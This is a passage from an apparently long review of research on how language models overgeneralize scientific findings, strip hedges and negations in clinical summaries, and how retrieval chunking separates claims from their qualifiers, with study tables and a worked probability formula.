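This is because Peters and Chin-Yee define a generic as a present-tense statement, and a recommendation such as "should be considered" is also in the present tense. Any text with a generic or a recommendation therefore has a present-tense claim, so whether the whole text counts as generalized depends only on whether it states any result in the present tense. The generic row can exceed the total because adding a generic in the summary doesn't change the overall classification if the abstract already has a present-tense claim.

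This doesn't prove that most of the overgeneralizations were only changes of tense. The totals are consistent with the possibility that all of GPT-4 Turbo's 41 also dropped a number or a patient group, or that none did. For the newer models, including the three behind the range of 26 to 73%, the published tables don't separate the kinds of shift. Recounting the coded texts, which Peters and Chin-Yee have made public, could settle the question.

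Their examples suggest that the overgeneralizations they counted vary in seriousness. DeepSeek summarized a study of bariatric surgery by writing that the surgery "is associated" with less cancer than nonsurgical care in adults with obesity. The abstract had "was associated", but the summary kept the same patients, comparison and outcome. It counts as one overgeneralization, as does the dulaglutide summary. In another example, classified as a change of tense, the abstract reported that healthy habits were "associated with" a lower risk of diabetes in women who had had it in pregnancy, and ChatGPT-4o wrote that each habit "lowers the risk". Turning a correlation into a cause is a more serious error there than changing the tense.

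The measure can also miss lost details. "Dulaglutide was effective and safe in youths with type 2 diabetes" would pass as restricted, although it omits the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks. Peters and Chin-Yee mention that leading medical journals prefer the past tense for results, so a model that used the present tense would score worse than those journals even if it kept every number.

### Whether readers notice

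The argument for counting a change of tense as overgeneralization is that "was effective" describes the patients in one trial, whereas "is effective" extends the finding to other patients now. The Utrecht University article gives the example of "The treatment was effective in this study" becoming "The treatment is effective", and quotes Chin-Yee's warning that such changes can mislead readers. But the second version also drops "in this study", which may mislead readers more than the change of tense.

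Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, tested the effect of tense alone. They took 18 real headlines, such as "Plasma therapy helps critically ill Covid-19 patients", and wrote two more versions of each, with "helped" and "helps some". Each of 101 adults saw one version of every headline and estimated, among other things, what percentage of such patients would benefit. The average estimates were 54.2% for "helps", 55.0% for "helped" and 50.0% for "helps some". The past tense made no detectable difference to these estimates or to ratings of the finding's importance, the study's size or how well the result would extend to people from diverse backgrounds. Adding "some" lowered the estimate by only about four points. Clelland and Haigh conclude that writers who want to limit a claim have to do so explicitly.

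A later study by Peters and a different team suggests that tense matters more. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in those two fields. Each person saw six conclusions as generics ("statins reduce..."), six in the past tense and six with a hedge, either "might" or "the study suggests that". Participants rated on five-point scales how widely each conclusion applied, how credible it was and how much it would affect them, for instance whether they would share it. The researchers also collected 50 sets of responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

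Across all raters, including the models, the past tense lowered ratings of how widely a conclusion applied by 0.36 points, and hedging by 0.30. Switching from generic to past-tense wording lowered psychologists' ratings by 0.49 points more than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' by 0.24 points more. Peters and colleagues accept that past-tense wording may therefore not reliably stop lay readers from overgeneralizing. This weakens the case for treating a change of tense alone as an error, at least in summaries for the public. It also casts doubt on Peters and Chin-Yee's suggestion that developers make their models write such summaries in the past tense.

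The bigger differences were in how each group read generics. The table gives the gap from laypeople's ratings, in points on the five-point scale.

| Group | Applies widely | Credible | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

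A psychologist who writes "people overestimate..." probably means something narrower than the public will understand. So a summary that copies the sentence exactly can still give lay readers too broad an idea of the finding.

Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Among people who chose one, 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and 6% preferred the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its responses. DeepSeek-V3.1, which had rated generics as applying most widely, chose it in only 4%, so a model's ratings may be a poor guide to what it writes.

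There are other reasons for caution. Fifty responses from one model are repeated samples from the same system, unlike answers from 50 different people. The conclusions were shown without the rest of the articles. A high rating could also mean that someone recognized a sentence as sweeping without believing it, and Peters and colleagues acknowledge that their questions couldn't distinguish recognition from belief.

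### The source as the only standard

Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether a summary went beyond its source, not whether the evidence justified a broad claim. They argue that someone who asks only for a summary of a text should get what the text claims, without the model extending it. They accept that science depends on generalizing and that the public wants to know what a result means now. But Peters told Live Science, in *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, that generalization can seem "benign, or even helpful" until it has changed the meaning of the research.

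This standard is reasonable for a summarizer, but some of the cases it covers are milder than the word "overgeneralization" suggests. The Utrecht University article goes further and reports that models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, although the study didn't measure whether the conclusions were inaccurate.

Grawitch argues that discussion sections generalize more than abstracts, which could make the abstract too strict a standard. The results for full articles count against this, because the models' summaries still had an odds ratio of 6.72 when compared with the articles themselves. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, also casts doubt on the premise. He had a language model, GPT-OSS 120B, rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of each paper. Outside the social sciences and humanities,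 claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. One model's ratings of strength don't settle a question about breadth, but they don't support the idea that abstracts are the most careful part of a paper.

Checking a summary against the paper's abstract is too lenient a test if the abstract itself overstates the findings. In *Generalization bias in science*, Peters, Krauss and Braganza argue that researchers generalize automatically, often without enough evidence. A model that repeats an overbroad claim from the abstract passes the test, while a model that narrows the claim to fit the data is marked as undergeneralizing.

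### Newer models

The models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested date from 2023 to early 2025, and no replication on 2026 models appears to have been published. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not reliably find the same shifts. He used only one article, Peters and Chin-Yee's own, and calls the test anecdotal.

The closest recent evidence comes from a harder task, in which AI systems search many sources and write long reports. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, extracted each report's main conclusions and had one agent search the cited documents for support and another for anything that limited or contradicted the claim. An LLM judge then scored how far each conclusion went beyond all that evidence, from 1 (not at all) to 5. The researchers regard a score of 3 or more as materially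 misleading. Across four sets of questions, 25 to 27% of conclusions from GPT Sol 5.6 scored that high, compared with 45 to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

These rates can't be compared with the earlier ones, because the judge looked for ignored counterevidence as well as excessive scope and would not have counted a change of tense alone. They do show that models released in 2026 still draw conclusions broader than their sources allow. Peters and Chin-Yee's advice to choose Claude for summarizing science is also risky to rely on, since Claude Opus 5.5 overstated its evidence almost twice as often as GPT Sol 5.6 on this task.

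## Summaries that sound more certain than the source

A summary can keep a trial's patients, dose and time limit and still overstate the finding by turning "may reduce" into "reduces". Peters and Chin-Yee's coding would miss that change because both versions are in the present tense. Belem and colleagues tested for such changes by having language models rewrite sentences about science and chest X-rays. They found that most of the models made claims more certain more often than less certain.

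### Counting shifts in certainty

Their measure, certainty distortion, is the share of a model's outputs that express a different level of certainty from the source. It adds together upward and downward shifts. With δ as the certainty of the output minus that of the source,

certainty distortion = share of outputs with δ > 0 + share of outputs with δ < 0

If 30 of 100 rewrites are more certain than their sources and 15 are less certain, the distortion rate is 45%, and the model raises certainty twice as often as it lowers it. Any shift counts, however small, so the rate doesn't measure how much certainty changed.

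The first set of sources contained 397 one-sentence findings from research papers in fields such as biology, psychology and computer science. The second contained 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports at a Boston hospital, half of them chosen because they expressed uncertainty. Five models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the scientific findings as a *New York Times* journalist might, and the X-ray sentences in plain language for patients.

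To estimate δ, Belem and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini the source and the rewrite without labels and asked which presented its main finding more confidently. The options were "clearly" or "slightly" for either text, or "no clear difference". They asked once in each order and treated a pair as unchanged if the two answers favoured different texts. The model's judgments matched average human opinion somewhat better than a typical human rater's did.

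The table gives certainty distortion for each model and task, in percent.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, plain language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 |
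| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 49.4 |

Rewriting findings as news produced the most distortion. In one paper, the researchers wrote that their studies "provide evidence that" growth factors can make amputation wounds regenerate. GPT-5.4 nano kept those words, while Claude Haiku 4.5 began its version with "Scientists have discovered". Plain paraphrasing also changed the certainty of many findings, although the task gives a model little reason to do so. For example, Gemini paraphrased "may be strongest" as "is strongest".

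Some shifts in certainty involve no words that would be on a list of hedges. In another of the papers, three in four participants "perceived" alcohol advertisements to break the advertising code. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed "perceived" to "identified", which treats the participants' opinion as correct.

Distortion was much lower for X-ray reports. Belem and colleagues suggest that models may reuse familiar phrasings for scientific claims because their training data included similar ones, whereas a finding about one patient's chest is new. The prompts could also explain part of the gap. The prompt for scientific paraphrases included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the source, which makes it harder to keep a phrase like "may be associated with". The prompt for X-ray paraphrases had no such instruction, and the one for plain-language versions required the model to preserve all clinical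 information.

### Which way certainty moved

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, in both science and X-ray sentences. GPT-5.4 nano and LLaMA 3.3 raised and lowered certainty about equally often in science sentences. In X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4 nano raised it three times as often as it lowered it, while LLaMA 3.3 lowered it more often (about 20% of outputs) than it raised it (about 12%).

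A heavily hedged sentence has much more room to become more certain than an emphatic one, so an excess of upward shifts could just mean that the sources were cautious. To check, Belem and colleagues ranked the sources by certainty and compared the least certain quarter with the most certain. All the models except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50 to 75% of the most tentative scientific findings, but lowered that of only 20 to 50% of the most confident ones. For X-ray sentences the figures were 25 to 30% and under 16%, although LLaMA 3.3 again did not fit the pattern. The figures for tentative sentences are a better guide to whether a "may" will survive than the overall averages, which include many sentences with no hedge to lose.

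Most of the five models are small and cheap, so the researchers also tried larger versions of three. The table shows the results for news rewriting, as percentages of outputs.

| Model | More certain | Less certain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2 | 21.1 | 44.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1 | 24.4 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 46.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 74.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 66.8 |
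| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 69.5 |

Within the Claude family, larger models changed certainty less often, mainly because they exaggerated less. GPT-5.4 changed certainty about as often as GPT-5.4 nano but, unlike nano, it weakened findings more often than it strengthened them, by about two to one. A lean toward certainty is therefore common but not universal, and it can depend on the task. When GPT-5.4 paraphrased X-ray sentences, it raised certainty in 16.2% of them and lowered it in 2.8%. Model size made no consistent difference on that task.

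### How large the shifts were

Most of the shifts in news rewriting were slight. If only the judge's "clearly" answers count, the share of rewrites with a shift falls from 44–75% to 4–16% across the five original models. Four of the five still strengthened claims more often than they weakened them. An older classifier, which scores each text separately and is less sensitive to small differences, found shifts in 29–42% of the same rewrites. The 75% figure therefore counts all detectable changes, including many that a casual reader might not notice. Slight changes can still matter in a systematic review, where "probably reduces" and "reduces" indicate different grades of evidence.

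A model that shortens a sentence may drop hedges to save space. Belem and colleagues found that shorter outputs were more likely to be too certain. But when they looked only at news rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models still raised certainty in about 45 to 55% of cases.

Journalists also drop hedges. The collection pairs each scientific finding with a sentence from a news story, and the judge detected a shift in 23.9% of those sentences, about half the rate for the best of the five models. Belem and colleagues warn that this is not a controlled comparison, because the journalists worked under different conditions and may have had more context and different aims.

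The choice of pairs may also have made the journalists look more accurate than they are. The researchers kept only findings whose news version people had rated as a close match, which probably removed some of the worst distortions, but they didn't filter the models' outputs this way. They also cite earlier studies suggesting that news and other media inflate around 30% of scientific findings. A fair test would give journalists and models the same findings and the same instructions.

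### Whole abstracts and reports

The experiments so far used single sentences, but people usually ask for summaries of longer texts. Belem and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 500 research abstracts and the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. The models paraphrased each abstract and summarized it in one sentence. They also paraphrased each report and explained it to a patient. The judge matched claims in the output to claims in the source, then compared their certainty.

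Distortion fell to 15–25% of matched claims in abstracts and 2–5% of matched sentences in X-ray reports. But the shifts in abstracts were more one-sided. Every model, including GPT-5.4 nano and LLaMA 3.3, raised certainty at least three times as often as it lowered it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 raised it 11 times as often.

The lower rates don't show that models treat long texts more carefully. Half of the single X-ray sentences were included because they expressed uncertainty, while most sentences in a full report are plain descriptions with no hedge to lose. The judge also scored only claims that appeared in both texts, so a one-sentence summary that omitted five hedged claims and copied a sixth exactly would have zero distortion. Belem and colleagues call these results initial evidence because they have not yet checked the matching step against human judgments.

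### Hedged and negated findings in clinical notes

A doctor may order another scan for "possible pneumonia" but go straight to treatment for "pneumonia". Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested whether models preserve this difference in longer documents. They collected 1,200 discharge-summary sections, radiology sections and pathology reports, averaging 572 words. A rule-based program searched these for phrases that show how certain a medical finding is. It marked 9,184 findings and sorted them into five levels of certainty.

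| Level | Typical wording | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no evidence of" | 3,233 |
| Probably present | "likely" | 2,147 |
| Possibly present | "may represent" | 2,631 |
| Undetermined | "unclear" | 467 |
| Only something to check for | "rule out" | 706 |

The scale has no level for a finding that is definitely present. If a model deletes the hedging phrase and leaves only the diagnosis, Du and colleagues count the result separately, as a definite assertion.

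Three models from 2025 each wrote a handoff summary for the next clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. The table's first column of figures gives the percentage of marked findings that the researchers located anywhere in the output. The other columns give percentages of those retained findings.

| Task and model | Retained | Same level | Made definite | Other shift | Unexplained |
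|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 43 | 42 | 7 | 8 |
| Handoff, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 46 | 38 | 7 | 9 |
| Handoff, gpt-oss-120b | 53 | 44 | 38 | 8 | 10 |
| Patient, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33 | 34 | 45 | 5 | 16 |
| Patient, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47 | 39 | 43 | 6 | 13 |
| Patient, gpt-oss-120b | 48 | 38 | 43 | 6 | 14 |

By this count, the models kept the original level of certainty for 34 to 46% of the findings they retained and turned about two in five into definite statements. They added doubt to only 1 or 2%. Telling the models to keep hedged statements hedged reduced the loss of hedges but did not eliminate it.

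Du and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify 500 findings directly, giving it a short excerpt and the definitions of the levels. It was right 78.4% of the time, doing best on absent findings and worst on possible ones. The researchers infer that models can recognize hedges but give them low priority when rewriting. That is plausible, but the comparison is loose because a model rewriting a whole note gets no definitions and must handle many findings at once.

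### Problems with the two-in-five figure

Some of the apparent losses may come from the labels. Two of the researchers, both with medical backgrounds, checked 891 of the program's findings and judged 82% correct on average. If the program attached "no" to the wrong finding, an accurate summary could look like a distortion. The certainty levels also overlap. Du and colleagues give "suspicious for" as an example of "probably present" in one place but list it under "possibly present" in another, and their full list puts "possible" in two levels.

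They counted a finding as retained if the output contained the same words, a variant form, or a phrase with the same code in a medical dictionary. A patient version might replace "pleural effusion" with "extra fluid around your lungs", which this search could easily miss. This may partly explain why so few findings seemed to survive in the patient versions.

A retained finding should have kept its level of certainty, become definite, or moved toward or away from certainty, but the last column of the table shows that these outcomes add up to only 84 to 92%. The paper does not explain what happened to the rest.

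The biggest difficulty is negations, which make up more than a third of the marked findings. "No evidence of pneumonia" contains no doubt for a model to remove, yet Du and colleagues give no separate results for such findings. They also don't explain how they assigned levels to the models' outputs. Their list of phrases includes "no", "denies" and "absent" but omits the very common "not", so if they reused it, "You do not have pneumonia" could count as a definite statement that the patient has it. If their method did handle "not" correctly, some of the definite statements may completely reverse the original finding, which is far worse than losing a hedge. Either way, it would be wrong to conclude that two in five *hedged* findings became definite.

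Another experiment on hospital records had a very different result. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) had a model insert a diagnosis into each of 300 patients' records. The diagnosis was not in the original record and was worded as an unresolved possibility. Other models then summarized the hospital stay. The main one, Gemma 4 26B, included 25% of the planted diagnoses that often occur with the patient's main illness and 16% of the others, and it almost always presented them as possible. The diagnosis appeared as confirmed in no more than 0.6% of cases. A clinician reviewed 24 cases and found that all ten diagnoses carried over into the summaries were still hedged.

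These models can keep a hedge while condensing a long record. But the planted diagnoses may have been an easy test, because the rest of the record often didn't support them. In a real case of suspected pneumonia, the fever and the X-ray might lead a model to state the diagnosis as fact.

Liu and colleagues also show that a summary can be harmful even when it preserves a hedge. The clinician judged 14 of the 24 planted diagnoses to be unsupported, and seven of those appeared in the summary. Five of the seven seemed likely to cause unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

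### Why the rates are so far apart

For X-ray reports, Belem and colleagues found that 2 to 5% of sentences changed in certainty. Du and colleagues, whose documents include radiology reports, found that about 40% of retained findings became definite. Much of this gap could come from what each team counted. Suppose that a report contains three marked findings and 18 plain sentences such as "The heart is normal in size":

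> Possible pneumonia. Pleural effusion cannot be excluded. No fracture.

A model keeps the 18 plain sentences but shortens the rest to "Pneumonia. Possible pleural effusion." It has made one finding definite, kept the level of another and dropped the third. The distortion rate could be any of these:

| What is counted | Changed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole texts | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Marked findings that reappear | 1 of 2 | 50% |
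| All marked findings in the source | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| All sentences that reappear | 1 of 20 | 5% |

Du and colleagues used the second method, and Belem and colleagues used the fourth for full reports. In their single-sentence experiments, the sentence was the whole text, as in the first row.

The tasks also differed. A handoff summary has to condense a long note, and its prompt called for only the most important information. The prompts for rewriting X-ray reports kept the output much closer to the source. The patient versions, for example, were numbered lists with one observation per item, in the original order.

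Belem and colleagues counted even a slight shift as a change, whereas a finding in the clinical notes had to change level, so replacing "may represent" with "could represent" would not count. That stricter threshold should have made the rate lower in the clinical notes, but the rate was higher, so the gap must come from the unit, the task, the models or errors in labelling. Neither study gives a general rate at which AI summaries lose hedges. The most useful figures for that purpose are probably the ones for tentative single sentences, 25 to 30% in X-ray reports and 50 to 75% in science for most models, though they include slight shifts.

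### Negations that disappear or flip

Losing a negation can reverse a finding. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents a form on which clinicians rate AI summaries. As an example of a false summary, the paper describes one in which a patient still has active disease, although the patient's last scan was "negative for active cancer."

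*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) is the best source for counts. GPT-4 wrote 450 notes from transcripts of primary care consultations, and doctors compared all 12,999 sentences with the transcripts. They found 191 hallucinations (sentences the transcript did not support), of which 56 were negation errors. Most of the negation errors appeared in the plan for the patient's care and contradicted what was said in the consultation. Asgari and colleagues consider negation errors the most concerning type, because a reader without the transcript may be unable to tell which version is true.

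That is one negation error in about 230 sentences, or one for every eight notes. The total covers 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures. One experiment, in which GPT-4 first broke the transcript into separate facts, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. A hospital using a good prompt could expect fewer errors.

A model can also leave out a negated finding, such as "no chest pain". The doctors marked 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences as wrongly omitted and thought that 286 of those omissions could affect diagnosis or treatment. The 56 errors don't include these omissions, and Asgari and colleagues don't report how many of the omitted sentences were negations.

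*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, mentions hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest is the GPT-4 figure, which is a share of sentences, not of notes. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so if the errors fell at random, about 35% of notes would contain at least one.

Smaller studies suggest that the mix of errors depends on the system and the kind of document. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports 19 hallucinations at a Japanese hospital, classified into the same types, and none was a negation error. If negation errors had been as common there as in the GPT-4 notes, the chance of finding none among 19 would be about 1 in 700.

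A summary can also add a false negation. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a system that recorded medication histories from video of simulated interviews. The system got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, mostly dates of birth and details of medicines. In one case, it recorded no known allergies for a person who was allergic to prawns. This may be more dangerous than leaving the allergy field blank, because a clinician who reads it will assume that somebody has already asked about allergies and may not ask again.

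## Qualifiers cut off by splitting documents into chunks

In a RAG system, the chunk that contains a claim may not include the claim's qualifiers. The risk depends on how the software splits the text and how far the qualifiers are from the claim.

### Ways to split a document

Fixed-size splitting cuts a document after a set number of tokens, even in the middle of a sentence. Many systems repeat the last few tokens of each chunk at the start of the next. This overlap means a sentence at the boundary may appear whole in at least one chunk. In *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Śmigielski, Rajkowski and colleagues (2026) used chunks of 512 tokens (roughly 400 words), which they call a common choice, with an overlap of 50 tokens.

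Sentence-based splitting also aims for a target length but moves each cut to the end of a sentence. Recursive splitting cuts at paragraph breaks first, then at line breaks and finally at spaces, but only if a piece is still too long. Both methods usually keep "may" in the same chunk as its verb, but a caveat in the next sentence can still end up in another chunk.

Semantic splitting compares the embeddings of sentences and groups the ones on similar subjects. *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Moslonka, 2026) merged neighbouring sentences if their similarity exceeded 0.5, up to a target size. *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) started a new chunk wherever the similarity dropped sharply. Grouping by subject makes sense for finding answers, but it could separate a caveat from the claim it qualifies,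 because a caveat often changes the subject. The inhaler report moves from night-time attacks to smokers to liver disease in three sentences, and a semantic splitter might cut at either change.

### Four ways to lose a qualifier

Sometimes only an earlier section names the population. The full version of the inhaler trial describes "adults with mild asthma" in its methods, but its results might mention only "participants", so a chunk from the results wouldn't show who they were. Pronouns cause a similar problem. If a chunk begins with "It should not be given to people with liver disease", the index still contains the warning but no longer links it to Inhaler X.

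An exception can also come in a later sentence. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (Hiray, Shah and colleagues, 2026) quotes an agreement that sets the minimum payment at 2% of the balance or $15, whichever is greater, plus any overdue amounts. The next sentence makes an exception for balances under $15, which must be paid in full. A model that received only the first sentence would tell someone who owes $12 to pay $15.

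Research papers usually discuss their limitations near the end, so a caveat such as "The trial was too short to assess long-term safety" could come thousands of tokens after the result it limits.

A chunk boundary can also separate a list from its heading. Suppose an inhaler's leaflet lists "people with liver disease" and "children under 12" under the heading "Do not use in:". A chunk that begins just below the heading contains only the patient groups, which a model could easily mistake for the people the inhaler is meant to treat.

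Statutes contain many such lists. *CRAwLeR* (2026), which covers legal search across cross-references, splits Polish statutes at line breaks. One article in its examples lists a fire service chief's powers over firefighters assigned to civilian institutions. Each power has its own line, so "makes decisions on matters arising from the service relationship" becomes a separate chunk without the restriction to those firefighters. The paragraph that protects the powers of the civilian institution's head goes into another chunk.

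### The chance of separation

With chunks of 512 tokens and an overlap of 50, a new chunk begins every 462 tokens. The first chunk covers tokens 1 to 512 and the second covers 463 to 974. Suppose a claim, its qualifier and the text between them take up 200 tokens. This passage fits in the first chunk if it starts at token 313 or earlier. If it starts anywhere from 314 to 462, neither chunk contains all of it. That is 149 of 462 possible starting points, or about 32%.

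More generally, let L be the chunk length, o the overlap, and d the number of tokens from the start of the claim to the end of the qualifier. (If the qualifier comes first, d runs from its start to the end of the claim.) Chunks begin every L − o tokens. A chunk contains the whole stretch only if it begins no more than L − d tokens before the stretch does. The chance that some chunk does so is (L − d)/(L − o), or 1 if that fraction is larger than 1. The chance of separation is what remains:

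P(separated) = max(0, (d − o)/(L − o)) if d ≤ L

P(separated) = 1 if d > L

For the example above, this gives 150/462, again about 32%. The numerator is 150 instead of 149 because the formula treats position as continuous. If the stretch is no longer than the overlap, the risk is zero.

The table applies the formula to several settings. Researchers have used all of them except the overlap of 200.

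| Chunk length | Overlap | d = 60 | d = 200 | d = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 25 | 7% | 36% | 100% |
| 512 | 50 | 2% | 32% | 100% |
| 512 | 200 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 900 | 160 | 0% | 5% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0% | 11% | 56% |

The formula assumes that a chunk boundary is equally likely to fall anywhere in the text. In any one document the boundaries are fixed, because the first chunk starts at the first token and the rest follow from that, so the 32% is an average over many claims in long documents. Splitters that respect sentences or headings depart further from the assumption. They are less likely to cut through a short paragraph, but one that always cuts at headings will always separate the results from the limitations section, however close together they are.

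The five-sentence inhaler report is about 55 tokens long, so on its own it fits in one chunk. If it were a paragraph in a longer paper, a 512-token splitter would separate its first words from its last about 1% of the time. Very small chunks are riskier. The passage from the sentence about attacks to the liver warning is three sentences long. Five-sentence chunks with no overlap would split it whenever it starts at the fourth or fifth sentence of a chunk, which is 40% of the time.

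In the full version of the trial, the sentence about long-term safety might end 3,000 tokens after the claim about attacks begins. Any setting in the table would then always separate the two. Even chunks of 8,000 tokens with an overlap of 800 would separate them about 31% of the time.

If a claim and its qualifier fall in separate chunks, the search may still return both. But the qualifier can be lost even when the chance of separation is low. Suppose the claim occupies tokens 470 to 490 and its qualifier ends at token 650. The chunk that starts at token 463 contains both, so the formula counts them as together. But the search may return the previous chunk, which ends at token 512 and contains the claim without the qualifier.

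More overlap lowers the risk but makes the index larger, a trade-off that *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) describes. Raising the overlap from 50 to 200 tokens keeps any 200-token stretch whole in at least one chunk, but the index holds 48% more chunks. Tuning for search scores can also favour small overlaps. *Chunk Twice, Embed Once* (2025), a study of chemistry texts, found that average retrieval scores fell at most chunk sizes as the overlap grew, and that most of the best 1% of configurations had an overlap of 32 tokens or fewer. With 512-token chunks, an overlap of 32 would split a 200-token stretch 35% of the time.

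### What splitters cut in real documents

Researchers do not yet seem to have counted how often splitting separates claims from their qualifiers. The closest measurement is by de Moura Júnior, Lelong and Blangero (2026). In *Adaptive Chunking*, they ran several splitters on 33 legal, technical and social science documents and counted how often a boundary separated a pronoun from the name or noun it stood for, and how often one broke up a block such as a paragraph, a table, or a heading with its text.

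| Splitter | Average chunk, tokens | Pronoun pairs cut | Blocks cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sentences per chunk | 146 | 13.7% | 38.1% |
| Semantic | 693 | 2.5% | 8.7% |
| Recursive, default settings of the LangChain software | 773 | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| Recursive, the researchers' own, up to 1,100 tokens | 878 | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Keeping sentences whole isn't enough, since the splitter that never cut a sentence did the most damage. Its chunks were also by far the shortest, which probably explains most of the difference. The pronoun figures are relevant to warnings that begin with "It", and the block figures to lists with a heading. They are a poor guide to distant qualifiers, because writers normally keep a pronoun close to the noun it replaces. The risk of being separated from its claim would be much higher than 1 to 14% for a limitation in another section.

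### Missing exceptions in contracts and policies

Hiray and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that exceptions go missing. They asked GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, 140 questions about fees, interest and payments under real credit card agreements. In one condition, the model received the whole agreement, typically 13,000 to 20,000 tokens. In the other, software split the agreement at its headings, divided long sections into chunks of about 900 tokens with 160 tokens of overlap, and gave the model the eight highest-ranked chunks.

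The share of answers within 0.2% of the correct figure fell from 75.5% with the whole agreement to 72.9% with chunks. With a tolerance of 5%, it fell from 85.5% to 80.1%. Those drops are about four and eight questions, so chance could account for some of the difference. But after inspecting the answers by hand, Hiray and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to incomplete context, including conditions, exceptions and links between sections that the retrieved chunks did not fully capture.

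Eight chunks of 900 tokens cover between a third and a little over half of such an agreement, so the model received much of the text and exceptions still went missing. At these settings, the formula gives only a 5% risk of splitting a 200-token stretch. Most of the missing conditions were therefore probably far from the rules they limited, or in chunks that the search ranked too low. The experiment cannot separate these causes, because splitting and search changed together.

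Giving a model the whole document does not solve the problem either. Hiray and colleagues analyzed 50 wrong answers that the same model gave when it had the full agreement, and 27 missed a condition.

Abaskohi, Laradji and colleagues (2026), in *SPROUTRAG*, give an example from a software services contract. One sentence caps the provider's liability at the fees the client paid over the previous 12 months. Two sentences later, the contract lifts its limits for breaches of confidentiality, gross negligence, wilful misconduct and certain duties to cover the client's losses. The query was whether the agreement limited liability, and with what exceptions.

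A system that chooses a splitting method to suit the text returned only the cap. Another, which adds a related sentence to each one it finds, returned the cap and a list of excluded damages but also omitted the exceptions. SproutRAG, the researchers' own system, can retrieve larger groups of sentences and returned the full clause. A client whose provider had leaked confidential data could conclude from either incomplete result that the cap applied.

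The cap and its exceptions together take up only about 85 tokens, so 512-token chunks with an overlap of 50 would separate them about 8% of the time. The danger here came from retrieving one or two sentences at a time, which helps match a question precisely. The winning system's designers chose this single case as an illustration, so it shows how an exception can be lost but not how often.

Kumar, Kshirsagar and Ryan (2026), in *CA-RAG*, had models draft data-sharing agreements from collections of policies on health, education and finance. For a section on transfers to third parties, an ordinary search found general passages about data sharing but frequently missed obligations that the section needed. One such obligation forbids the recipient to pass data on without a legal basis, and another concerns how long the recipient may keep it. The researchers define a retrieval omission rate for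 the top k passages:

omission rate = 1 − (mandatory clauses that the top k passages support / all mandatory clauses)

If an agreement needs 20 clauses and the retrieved passages support 15 of them, the omission rate is 25%. A search can therefore have a high omission rate even if every passage it returns is relevant.

This study is indirect evidence about splitting, though. Kumar and colleagues used chunks of 1,000 tokens with an overlap of 100, and their method added the likely obligations to the query without changing the chunks. With six passages per section, the search found 60% of the known relevant passages, up from 54%. At least some of the missing evidence was therefore already in chunks that a better query could find. They also compared the obligations each system omitted by reading examples and labelling the omissions high, medium or low, not by counting them.

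### What chunking benchmarks score

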